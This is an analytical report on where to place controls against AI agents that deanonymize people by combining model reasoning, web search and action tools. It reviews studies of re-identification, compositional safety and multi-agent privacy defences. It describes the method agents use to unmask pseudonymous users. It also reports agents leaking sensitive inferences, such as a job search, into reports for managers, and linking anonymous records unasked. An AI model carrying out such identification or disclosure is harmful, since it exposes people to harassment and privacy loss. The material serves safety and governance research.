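# Governing dangerous AI capabilities at the point where components are combined

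## What does it mean to govern a capability where components are combined?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email service, over several steps to complete a task. The combined system can do things that neither the model nor any one tool can do alone. Many safeguards on advanced AI apply to the model. Its developer measures what it can do, trains it to refuse some requests and protects its parameters from theft. Another approach puts safeguards where the parts of an agent are combined, for instance at a service that matches a set of clues to a named person. The choice between the two approaches matters most for capabilities that no single part has, such as naming the person behind a pseudonymous online account.

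### An example, step by step

Suppose a nurse writes on a public forum under a pseudonym. Over three years, the account's posts mention a job in a children's hospital, a part-time degree that ended in 2019, a move to a smaller city, and weekends spent coaching at a rowing club. After a quarrel, another user gives an AI agent the account's address and asks it to identify the nurse and write to them.

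The agent begins by reading the posts and pulling out clues that the nurse stated or that a reader could infer. It turns the clues into search queries and reads the pages that come back, which include a hospital's staff list, a rowing club's list of coaches and a university's list of graduates. This step is called retrieval, which means fetching information from the web or a database during a task. The agent then checks each possible person against the clues, drops those whose history conflicts with them and settles on one. Deciding which real person a set of records, a face or an account belongs to is called identity resolution. With a name, the agent can find a work email address, and it then calls an email service to send the message. The email service offers an action API (application programming interface), which lets software do something in the world. Other action APIs make payments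 or place orders.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built and tested an agent that carries out this sequence as far as the name. They summarised a user's activity on Hacker News, a technology forum, into a profile, then gave the profile to a model with web search and asked it to identify the person. To check the agent's answers, they chose people who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and they removed names, handles and other unique identifiers from what the agent received. The agent cost between one and four dollars per profile. It named about two thirds of these people correctly, though people who once published the link themselves are probably easier to find than most. The researchers think a skilled human investigator would recognise the same clues, but that the agent changes the cost of following them up.

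Their agent stopped once it had the name. It would need one more ordinary tool to send a message. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, written for developers, divides tools into data tools, such as web search, action tools, such as sending emails and texts, and orchestration tools, through which one agent calls another.

Any part that an agent draws on is a component, including the model. The components in the nurse's case are the forum, the model, a search engine and an email service. The model does the matching itself as it reads the search results, so there is no separate identity service. An agent with a photograph might instead send it to a face-search company and get a name back.

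Spreading the work over components also changes where anyone can check it. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, that a chatbot's operator could enforce privacy in one place, by filtering the answer before it reached the user. But an agent handles sensitive information in its queries, the pages it retrieves, the instructions it passes to tools and whatever it saves to memory. In the nurse's case, the final answer could be just "message sent", with the name appearing only in the search queries and the email.

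### Linkage, quasi-identifiers and re-identification

The vocabulary for the matching step predates agents and comes from people who publish data. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a hospital file that holds patients' names, their medical numbers, the rooms where staff saw them, the times, and the results of a test. Even after the hospital deletes the names and numbers, anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can match the two and learn who had which result.

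Linkage is the joining of records from different sources that concern the same person or thing, here the matching of the two lists. The room and the time are quasi-identifiers, facts that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination. Re-identification is attaching a name to data from which somebody had removed it. (Nobody removed a name from the nurse's posts, since the nurse never gave one. Researchers use the word for pseudonymous accounts all the same.)

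Whether a fact works as a quasi-identifier depends on its context. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes an invented table of six COVID-19 patients in South London, with an age band and a hospital area for each. Only one patient is in their twenties. That age band would normally reveal very little, but young patients were rare in the first week of admissions, and a reader who had also seen a news story might be able to identify the patient.

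It also depends on who holds the file. The same file can be personal data for a hospital that keeps the key and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to get it. The ICO calls this the "whose hands?" question. Garfinkel and colleagues avoid the word "anonymization" for a related reason, since a publisher cannot know whether a second list exists. So you cannot tell how dangerous a file is from the file alone, and the same is true of an agent's components.

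The hospital example differs from the nurse's in practice because a simple program can match two lists that each have a room column and a time column. Forum posts have no columns, so until recently a person had to read them.

### Five places for a rule

Between the nurse's posts and whatever happens after the message, there are five places where a rule could apply.

The earliest place to intervene is the source data. The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main US regulation on health privacy, offers a procedure called Safe Harbor, in which a hospital removes a fixed list of identifiers from records before sharing them. A forum has no such list, but it could limit how many posts an outsider may download, one of the measures Lermen and colleagues suggest.

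A rule can also attach to the model. Its developer might train it to refuse when a user asks who is behind a pseudonym.

A rule on joining results forbids matching sets of facts without removing any of them. For example, when a hospital gives records to a researcher, the two can sign a data use agreement, a contract that sets out how the researcher may use the data. The agreement can forbid the researcher from matching the records against any list of names. The ICO tells organisations to consider such bans, including those imposed by professional confidentiality, when they judge how likely identification is, even where the match is technically possible.

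The operator of an email service could intervene when an agent acts, by holding any message from the agent to a stranger until a person approves it. Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents includes approval checkpoints, according to JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)*.

The remaining option is to govern the harmful use that follows. A law against harassment applies to the user who threatens the nurse, however the user learned the name, even if a colleague let it slip. Such a law doesn't have to address AI, but it applies too late to keep the name secret.

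A combination point is a place where outputs of separate components are joined, or where the joined result becomes an action. Governing a capability there means putting rules on the joining or on the action. The combination point is not always as separate from the model as the list suggests. If a company sells identity lookups, the join happens on that company's computers, and the company can refuse a request or keep a log. In the nurse's case, the join happens while the model reads search results, so a rule on joining would have to work through whoever runs the model or the search engine, or through software between them.

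### The question, and the evidence that bears on it

The central question is whether it is better to control such capabilities where components are combined than in the model. The comparison has to use several criteria, because hardly anyone would be satisfied with a control that stopped every misuse by switching off web search for everybody.

Lawyers who study agents already divide governance between the model and the combination of components. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the European Union's AI Act for what it calls artifact-centric governance, meaning rules that attach to a discrete model or system. It argues that an agent's risks depend on the tools it can reach and the permissions it holds, and that both can change after a regulator has classified the system. It also argues that some risks should be handled in the model. Its example is an agent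 that reproduces sensitive training data, which the model's developer can prevent more reliably than the companies that build on the model can by each adding their own safeguard. The paper does not settle which kind of risk the nurse's case is.

Three kinds of evidence would help answer that. The first is whether removing a component removes the capability. An experimenter can take web search away from an agent, repeat the task and measure how often it still succeeds. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) does this with four models on interview transcripts. Controls on search can't prevent whatever a model can still do without it. The test is a limited guide to policy, though, because it removes all search, while a rule on one search company leaves the user free to go to another.

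A rule about a component also needs an operator who can carry it out. A search company sees the queries it answers, and an email service can delay a message. Nobody is in that position for an open-weight model, because users can download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement. Even when a component has an operator, the law may not cover it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the outside companies that supply agents with tools count as neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, which leaves their part in risk management mostly to contracts.

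Controls on linking data would also take away lawful uses. People often collect data in order to link it. Garfinkel and colleagues note that much medical research depends on hospitals sharing de-identified patient records, and that data holders often replace names with codes so that researchers can follow one patient over time. People also search by a few remembered facts to find an old classmate. A control at the source has drawbacks too, because the posts that identify the nurse are the ones other nurses come to the forum to read. These losses are harder to measure than an agent's success rate, because a blocked search for a classmate leaves no victim and usually no record.

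### Why data linkage is the main test case

Linkage has a long history, while most dangerous combinations of AI components are too new to have one. According to Garfinkel and colleagues, official statistical agencies have spent four decades on statistical disclosure control, the methods they use to publish or share data without revealing facts about individuals. They have tried rules at several of the five places, from deleting columns before release to letting approved researchers work only inside a locked facility. Outsiders have attacked the results, sometimes successfully, and published their methods, so both the controls and the attacks are on record, which is unusual.

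The US Supreme Court has also ruled several times on the scope of the Freedom of Information Act exemption that lets agencies withhold personal details whose release would invade somebody's privacy. Garfinkel and colleagues warn agencies that one release may combine with earlier or later ones to expose what each had tried to protect. The court disputes concern paper files and databases, but they raise the same question as the nurse example.

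Linkage also has the advantage that its results can be checked, because an experimenter who knows the right names can count how often an agent finds them. UK data protection law has a test that depends on such measurements. An organisation that wants to call its data anonymous must consider the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify people, including their cost and the time they take. The ICO says that a method deserves more weight as it becomes cheaper and more feasible, so a price of one to four dollars per profile is directly relevant to the test.

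The historical record is an imperfect guide to the agent's case, even within privacy. A statistical agency holds the data it protects, so it can decide who may match which data, and under what contract. No single party holds the clues about the nurse, which are spread across a forum, a hospital's staff page and a rowing club's website. The owners of these sites have no agreement with one another or with the person who runs the agent.

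## Why can harmless components combine into a dangerous capability?

### The arithmetic of intersecting facts

An average US ZIP code area has about 10,000 residents, about 12,000 Americans share any one date of birth, and knowing a person's sex rules out only half the population. None of these facts identifies anyone alone, but the three together usually match only one person. This is because the number of possible combinations is the product of the number of possible values for each fact, which quickly exceeds the number of people as facts are added.

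The U.S. Census Bureau counted 33,642 ZIP code areas in 2020, and a span of 80 years contains about 29,200 birth dates. With two sexes, that makes

33,642 × 29,200 × 2 ≈ 1.96 billion

cells. The Bureau put the population at 341.8 million in July 2025, in *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), so there is about one person for every six cells. If people fell into the cells at random, most cells would be empty and about 92% of the occupied ones would hold a single person. About 84% of people would be alone in their cell.

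Real populations are less evenly distributed than that. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated 61% from the same census and 63% from the 2000 census.

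Golle lacked the details of the earlier method and could not explain the gap, but Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for part of it. Sweeney had the number of residents in each ZIP code by age band, for example 19 to 24. That band allows 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex. If a ZIP code had 4,380 residents or fewer in the band, Sweeney counted all of them as probably unique, and if it had more, none of them. But 4,380 people scattered at random over 4,380 combinations do not get one each. Only about 37% of them would be alone. (Bands just over the threshold err in the other direction.)

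Golle instead took the number n of residents in a ZIP code who share a sex and a year of birth, assumed that births fall evenly over the year, and calculated how many of them would have a birthday to themselves:

n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

In a group of 100 people with the same ZIP code, sex and birth year, about 76 have a birthday that no one else in the group shares. In a group of 400, only about 134 do, or a third, so crowded areas pull the national figure down. Golle's lower estimate, that 63% of people are unique, is the better one to use. If a data publisher gives the month and year of birth but leaves out the day, that share drops to 4.2%, and with the year alone it drops to 0.2%. Making a single column less precise can therefore remove most of the combination's power to identify people.

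Identifying a person whose record is unique in a population requires a second list with names on it. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The hospital data that many US states collected and shared left out names and addresses, but often included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex alongside the diagnoses, which was enough to match patients to voters. According to Hayes (2014), writing in *American Scientist*, Sweeney used such a match in 1997 to find the hospital records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

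Hayes also reports an objection from Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University. A voter register leaves out everyone who isn't registered, so the only match on the list may be the wrong person. A later study by Sweeney and two colleagues gives some idea of how often this happens. They took 579 files from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers post their genetic data publicly, and matched 130 of them to a single entry in voter lists. That is fewer than a quarter of the files, well below what either estimate of uniqueness would suggest, but the project confirmed that at least 121 of the 130 names were correct.

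The same arithmetic applies to vaguer facts. Suppose one nurse in 50 works in a children's hospital, one in 20 finished a part-time degree in 2019 and one in 100 coaches rowing. If these facts are unrelated, one nurse in 100,000 fits all three. Related facts rule out fewer people. Information theorists measure this narrowing in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and Hayes calculates that 33 bits are enough to single out one person among 7.1 billion. This is how the agent that Lermen and colleagues built could match forum posts to names without a birth date. Other combinations reveal a fact by subtraction, as when two published totals differ by exactly one person's income.

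### A theorem about checking parts separately

Each fact about the nurse shrinks the list of candidates a little, but many combinations of tools are dangerous only when every component is present. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes every permission check on its individual tools while it reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. There would be no leak if the agent could not read the document or could not send anything out.

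Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formalized this pattern as a theorem. In Spera's model, a capability is anything a system can do, such as querying a database. The model is a directed hypergraph, which is a set of capabilities together with a set of one-way rules. Each rule has the form (S, T), meaning that a system with every capability in the set S also gains every capability in the set T. A rule can have several inputs, unlike a link in an ordinary graph, which connects only one thing to one other.

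A system's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach. To find it, we start with the capabilities the system has, apply every rule whose inputs are all present, add the outputs, and repeat until nothing new appears. Spera counts a system as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The smallest case has three capabilities, A, B and F, of which F is forbidden, and one rule, ({A, B}, {F}), which means that A and B together produce F. In the document example, A is reading the file, B is sending messages out, and F is leaking the contents. One agent has only A and another has only B. The rule needs both, so it applies to neither agent, and their closures are {A} and {B}. Neither closure contains F, so both agents pass inspection. When the agents are combined, the rule applies, and the closure of the pair is {A, B, F}. This case proves the theorem that two safe sets of capabilities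 can have an unsafe union.

A graph of one-to-one links cannot represent a danger that arises only when two components are combined. An arrow from A to F in such a graph means that A alone is enough for F. Leaving the arrow out omits the danger of the pair, while drawing it wrongly marks the first agent as dangerous on its own.

| Who is inspected | Hypergraph | Graph with no arrow to F | Graph with an arrow from A to F |
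|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with A | A | A | A, F |
| Agent with B | B | B | B |
| Both together | A, B, F | A, B | A, B, F |

An arrow from B to F would wrongly mark the second agent as dangerous. More generally, every path in such a graph starts from a single capability, so the pair can reach only what one of the two could already reach alone. Spera acknowledges that an engineer can get round this by adding an artificial node for "A and B". But the engineer has to know about the combination already to add that node.

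Rules with several inputs are common in ordinary tool use. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several earlier results at once. The figure counts these steps whether or not they are dangerous. Spera's worked example is a travel agent that can offer a discounted package only after booking a flight, a hotel and insurance. The figure depends partly on an automatic labelling rule, which two people checked on a tenth of the sequences. Spera's company, Minerva CQ, has a provisional patent on the method.

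### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is correct, so a developer who checks each part separately has no guarantee that the whole is safe. Spera concedes that the observation is old, and that security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions. Some of the paper's other results are weaker. For instance, Spera claims that capabilities bring diminishing returns, so that adding two together never gains more than the total from adding each separately. The three-capability example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, A alone adds one capability and B alone adds one, but the two together add three.

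The theorem does not imply that control should sit where the parts are combined. The developer could remove A from the first agent, which would put F out of reach but also lose everything else A was good for. Or somebody could test the pair before release. Spera's procedure for groups of agents is such a test. It pools the capabilities of all the agents and looks for a dangerous combination. Within the model, this takes little computation because capabilities never cancel each other out. If the full set is safe, every smaller set is safe too, so one calculation covers them all.

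Software engineers have long studied similar problems. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces the study of these failures to earlier work on feature interaction, where features that work alone misbehave together, and on combinatorial interaction testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger.

Testing the whole system is difficult for reasons outside the theorem. Spera's calculation takes the rules as given, but in practice someone has to find out that A and B lead to F, and an agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples to try. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a second formal result that makes this worse. It constructs agents that are each safe on every input when run alone and become unsafe together only if their index numbers match, so a tester who tries the wrong pairs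 won't find the danger.

Testing the combined system also works only if the system doesn't change afterwards. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, makes it easy to add tools whose interactions are hard to anticipate. A test before release covers only the tools the tester knew about. And when components A and B belong to different companies, perhaps nobody has both to test.

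Spera's companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), describes a telecom firm whose billing and payment agents are each safe but reach a forbidden capability together. A tester who ran these two agents together would have caught this, so Spera cannot be right that the combination would pass every check on pairs of agents.

These difficulties are a reason to check the system while it is in use, at least where its tools keep changing. But a check at the combination point requires much the same knowledge as a test, since it has to recognise dangerous combinations.

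### One agent and an ordinary request

The formal examples assume that someone has already listed the forbidden capabilities or conclusions. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what agents do without such a list and with no one attacking them.

In one paper's opening example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge on a bank statement, a matching lunch appointment in a calendar, an address book entry showing that the lunch guest is a recruiter at a competitor, and "non-compete validity" in the user's search history. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

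Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 invented tasks with this structure. To build each task, the researchers started with a sensitive conclusion, split it into two to five fragments, and hid each fragment in the output of a different tool, next to information the task needed. Then they wrote a harmless request that required all of those tools. They kept a task only if the combined outputs supported the conclusion and no single output did.

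Each model first saw the request and descriptions of six tools and chose which tools to use. It then received stored outputs from those tools and wrote its answer. Other models judged whether the answer completed the task and whether it stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion. People reviewed a random 30% of the benchmark and agreed with about 90% of those judgements.

Across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. The best model leaked it in 86.4%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two tools to 93.4% when it needed five. In a follow-up, two of the models could call tools one at a time, as a deployed agent would, and this made almost no difference.

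Qiao and colleagues warn that these rates do not estimate how often agents leak in real use, because every task was designed to contain a trap. Some of the secrets are also trivial. In one task, the secret is that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", which few people would mind a colleague knowing. But trivial secrets don't explain the result. The researchers rated the severity of each disclosure with a model's help, and in the 59 tasks with the most serious consequences, the agents still leaked 87.9% of the time.

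The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. The first was an added instruction, in three versions: report only what the task needs, keep to what suits the recipient and purpose, or follow privacy law and policy. In the four models tested with these instructions, leakage fell from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%, without reducing completion. The instructions worked better when the models reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning alone lowered leakage to 81.4%. Adding the instruction to report only what the task needs lowered it to 69.8%, but completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. With the privacy-law instruction, leakage was slightly higher, at 73.3%, and completion was 99.0%.

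The second remedy was to train one model, Qwen3-32B, on 1,500 examples of safe and useful answers and then on 1,800 pairs of better and worse ones. Some of the worse answers were needless refusals, so that the model would not learn to avoid leaks by refusing to help. After training, the model still leaked in 64.8% of 500 new tasks, down from 78.4%, and its completion rate fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.4%.

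Both remedies in this study act on the model. The researchers did not test a control between the tools, so the results don't show that control at the combination point would work better than safeguards in the model. Taking a tool away would not have helped, because the researchers made every relevant tool necessary for the task. A control would have to examine the finished answer before it reached the manager and recognise an inference that appears in none of the tool outputs. The model's behaviour can also affect whether a secret is revealed. In one task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same tools, received the same outputs and completed the work, but only Qwen3-32B revealed the secret.

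### Several agents with a piece each

In TOP-Bench, a single agent sees all the pieces of information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) divides them among several agents and adds an adversary who questions those agents. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows which customer bought which product, and a third holds insurance claims. The adversary learns that a customer named John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that John is privately worried about his heart.

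The study used 119 invented scenarios. They included harmless questions that also required answers from several agents, because a company may have good reasons to join its records, such as finding duplicate claims. The adversary, played by Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for what to ask and in what order, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to work out such a plan. The agents that held the data could answer or refuse each question.

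The researchers compared several defences. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about the question using only its own data. In the others, the agents also had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions. In some of these, they also estimated what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out, which the researchers call theory of mind. In another, one agent voted several times on whether to answer, and refused if any vote was against. In the last, all the agents pooled their records of questions and answers and voted together, and any agent could veto an answer.

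The first number in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the adversary failed completely, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With list and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
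| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Pooled records and joint vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Theory of mind blocked most attacks, but with Qwen3-32B and Gemini it also reduced harmless successes by 12 or 13 percentage points. The joint vote blocked nearly as many attacks without reducing harmless successes compared with plain reasoning. It is also the defence closest to a control at the combination point, because only it lets the agents see what the questioner has collected from all of them.

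With two of the three models, one agent voting repeatedly stopped more attacks than pooling did, so pooling does not seem to be what stops them. Its advantage is that the agents refuse fewer harmless requests, perhaps because they can tell more accurately when a combination is close to complete. With 119 scenarios, differences of a few points could be due to chance. No defence was good at both stopping attacks and allowing harmless requests. The best result Patil and colleagues found was for the joint vote with Gemini, which stopped the sensitive inference and allowed the matching harmless one 61.8% of the time.

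The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. Given only the list and the past questions, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of the attacks and Gemini blocked 39.1%. How well a rule requiring agents to watch for dangerous combinations works will therefore depend on the model applying it.

The two experiments also differ in who combines the facts. The operator of the expense-report assistant runs the agent that combines them, and could inspect its answer. In the second experiment, the adversary combines them where the defenders can't see, so the defenders can only decide which pieces to hand over. They did this fairly well with a shared record of questions and a list of combinations to avoid. The hospital, university and rowing club whose web pages identify the nurse have no such record or list.

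## How much of the capability comes from the model and how much from its tools?

A control on the agent that reads the hospital's, the university's and the rowing club's pages would have to act on the model, the search tool or both. The AgentDoxx experiments by Wen and Li help show what each contributes, because they compare different models using the same search tool, and the same model with and without that tool.

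### An experiment with known answers

Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews, with names removed, in which people describe how they use AI at work. An agent can propose a name for an interviewee, but an outsider has no sure way to confirm it. Wen and Li therefore built 822 artificial interviews around real people whose names they knew. These people had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users take questions about their lives and jobs, and had linked to web pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini then wrote each person's interview, stating or hinting at about half of the facts. Reviewers removed all personal names and any details that would identify the speaker at once, such as the title of the speaker's own book. Thirty readers tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better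 than guessing.

The researchers then told agents to identify the speakers. They tested nine models in 15 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned and whether it could search the web. Every agent that could search used the same commercial search service and could run at most ten searches per transcript. The researchers blocked results from r/IAmA itself. An agent could offer several names, and its answer counted as correct if one of them was right.

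### What search adds and what a better model adds

On the full set of 822 transcripts, the five strongest configurations each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers. Two of these used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Without search, these two models and a third open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still named between 15% and 28% using only what they had learned in training (parametric knowledge). So search added between 19 and 33 percentage points for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

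Search also changed how often an agent was confident. Kimi K3 gave high-confidence names for 39.4% of the transcripts with search and 12.3% without it, and more than nine in ten of those names were right in both cases. By contrast, the names DeepSeek-V4 Flash marked as most certain were right 99% of the time with search but only 55% without it. An agent's confidence can help users tell which names are likely to be right. Only 18% to 45% of all names from the six strongest search-enabled configurations were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of their high-confidence names.

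Wen and Li also compared models on a sample of 143 transcripts. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, named 11.2% of the speakers without search and 42.0% with it. Kimi K3, using the same search service, named 97.2%.

These percentages are so high because of how the researchers drew the sample. They grouped transcripts by how many of 12 configurations had named the speaker, from one to all 12, and picked at random within each group. That excluded every transcript on which all 12 had failed. The sample also over-represents easy cases. At least one configuration had named the speaker in 506 of the 822 transcripts. Kimi K3 had named the speaker in a little over three quarters of those 506, but in nearly all of the sampled transcripts. On the full set, GPT-4.1 Mini without search named only 2.8% of speakers. The sample is useful for comparing configurations, but it does not show how often an agent succeeds.

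Within the sample, giving GPT-4.1 Mini a search tool added 31 points, and then replacing GPT-4.1 Mini with Kimi K3, still with search, added another 55. The researchers do not report how Kimi K3 did without search on the same 143 transcripts, so some unknown part of the 55 points may come from Kimi K3 making better use of search. The two gains therefore don't show that the model matters nearly twice as much as the search tool.

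The full set allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5 Mini, with search but minimal reasoning, named 24.8% of the speakers, while the best open-weight model tested named 28% without search. A model that has learned enough about people in training can therefore do as well as a weaker model with a search engine.

Raising the reasoning effort also helped when the model and the search service stayed the same. GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 24.8% to 38.7%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 38.9% to 48.1%. The speaker's name also appeared in their search results more often, rising from 26.6% to 43.1% of transcripts for GPT-5 Mini and from 42.0% to 53.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Part of the search engine's apparent contribution therefore depends on the queries the model writes.

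Longer searches did not explain the differences in accuracy. The five strongest configurations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per transcript, but their accuracy differed by only 1.3 points. GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned off took 13 seconds and did as well as GPT-5 Mini, which took 127 seconds. A search company would probably prevent few identifications by limiting how long an agent could search, unless the limit was very short.

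### When the model already has a name in mind

When the speaker's name appeared in the search results, the agents gave the right answer in 91.2% of cases. But no configuration found the name in more than 53.3% of transcripts. Most failures therefore happened because the agent never retrieved a page with the right name.

However, the 91.2% figure exaggerates what search contributes, because a name can appear in the results after the model has guessed it and searched for it. Wen and Li classified a search as corroboration if the agent searched for the name before any results had shown it, and as discovery if the agent did so only after seeing the name in the results. They then ran the same transcripts again without search.

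| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by corroboration, share of all transcripts | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 81% | 80% |
| Correct by discovery, share of all transcripts | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Of these, still correct without search | 25% | 18% |

In most of the corroboration cases, the agent's first query already contained the name. The researchers estimate that controlling only retrieval would still allow about half of these two models' successful identifications.

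Discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration for the two Gemini models and for GPT-5.6 Terra at high reasoning effort. A control on search might therefore stop more of their identifications. But the researchers did not run these models without search, so we don't know how many of the same people the models could have named from memory.

### Naming people with no tools at all

The strongest evidence about parametric knowledge comes from newer models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single piece of writing, without web access, tools or a list of candidates. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine learning conference. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and had the records. Neither the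 reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers.

Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55.5% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, named 48.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol named 22.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, named 5.4%. None of the models had a search tool, so the tenfold difference between the best and worst comes from the models themselves.

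Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing a model had probably seen in training. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they gave Fable 5.2 each reviewer's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. The pattern was similar on Reddit, where Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and for 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time.

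More reasoning helped Fable 5.2 recall some of this knowledge. For Reddit accounts it rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at the maximum. For accounts it rated as very familiar, accuracy stayed near 90% at every setting.

Even in this test, an extra component helped. When Desai and colleagues added the conference's published list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt for 2,000 of the reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1% because some reviewers had opted out of the list. The conference could have withheld the list, but the model would still have been able to identify who wrote more than half of the reviews.

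### Joining records that are already to hand

Web search both finds information about possible people and supplies it to the model, which compares it with the clues. In several experiments, the agent is given all the records at the start, so it doesn't have to find them.

Lermen and colleagues needed this kind of experiment because they could not see how the commercial search engine in their web test chose its results, so they could not tell how much of the agent's success came from the model. In that test, the agent identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, and 90% of the names it offered were correct.

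The researchers built a second test without web search. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, they looked for the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A search step ranked the accounts by similarity to the profile. In a reasoning step, language models then examined the top 100 and picked one or none. The researchers measured recall, the share of people correctly matched, at a fixed precision, the share of proposed matches that are correct.

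| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching method from before language models | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search step alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and high-effort reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%, where the attacker can tolerate almost no mistakes. The gain was larger at 99% because the search step often found the right person without ranking them first. The search step also relied on language models to summarise the accounts and compare the summaries, so it isn't a pure measure of what a tool can do without a model.

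Lermen and colleagues considered whether their models had simply memorised who the users were. Extra reasoning improved the results, which they took as some evidence that memory was not the whole explanation. Desai and colleagues have since weakened that argument by finding that extra reasoning also helps a model recall people it has little knowledge of.

Another test of joining, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), used film ratings that Netflix had published without customers' names. Each agent received the records of 1,000 customers and a few ratings by one of them, with some of the scores and dates altered, and had to find that customer's record. It could read files and run code but had no web access. The paper compared the agents with a matching method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed by hand for this dataset in 2008.

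With only two known ratings, an agent using GPT-5 found the right customer 79.2% of the time. The older method scored 60.2% when it allowed dates to differ by up to 21 days, and 56.0% when it allowed up to 14. The 21-day score is the fairer comparison because the test shifted dates by up to 21 days. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, and its results varied widely between runs. With eight known ratings, both models and the older method found the right customer at least 97% of the time. So a better model helps most when there are few clues, and with enough clues a simple program does nearly as well.

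The same researchers tested whether agents join records when nobody asks them to. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives an agent two small tables, one of identified people and one of anonymous records, with exactly one person in both. The researchers paired each set of tables with three requests. One asked for an ordinary analysis, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more. Another asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third asked for a particular person's anonymous record.

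Claude 4.5 linked the person who appeared in both tables in 77% of the ordinary analyses, and GPT-5 did so in 13%. When the request named a target, the rates were 98% and 85%. Each figure comes from 60 cases with tables of only ten rows, so these rates don't show how often this would happen in a company's real databases. But the two models had the same tables and tools, so the difference on ordinary requests comes from the models. Blocking web search would not have prevented the match, because the user had already supplied both tables. Keeping the two tables apart would have prevented it.

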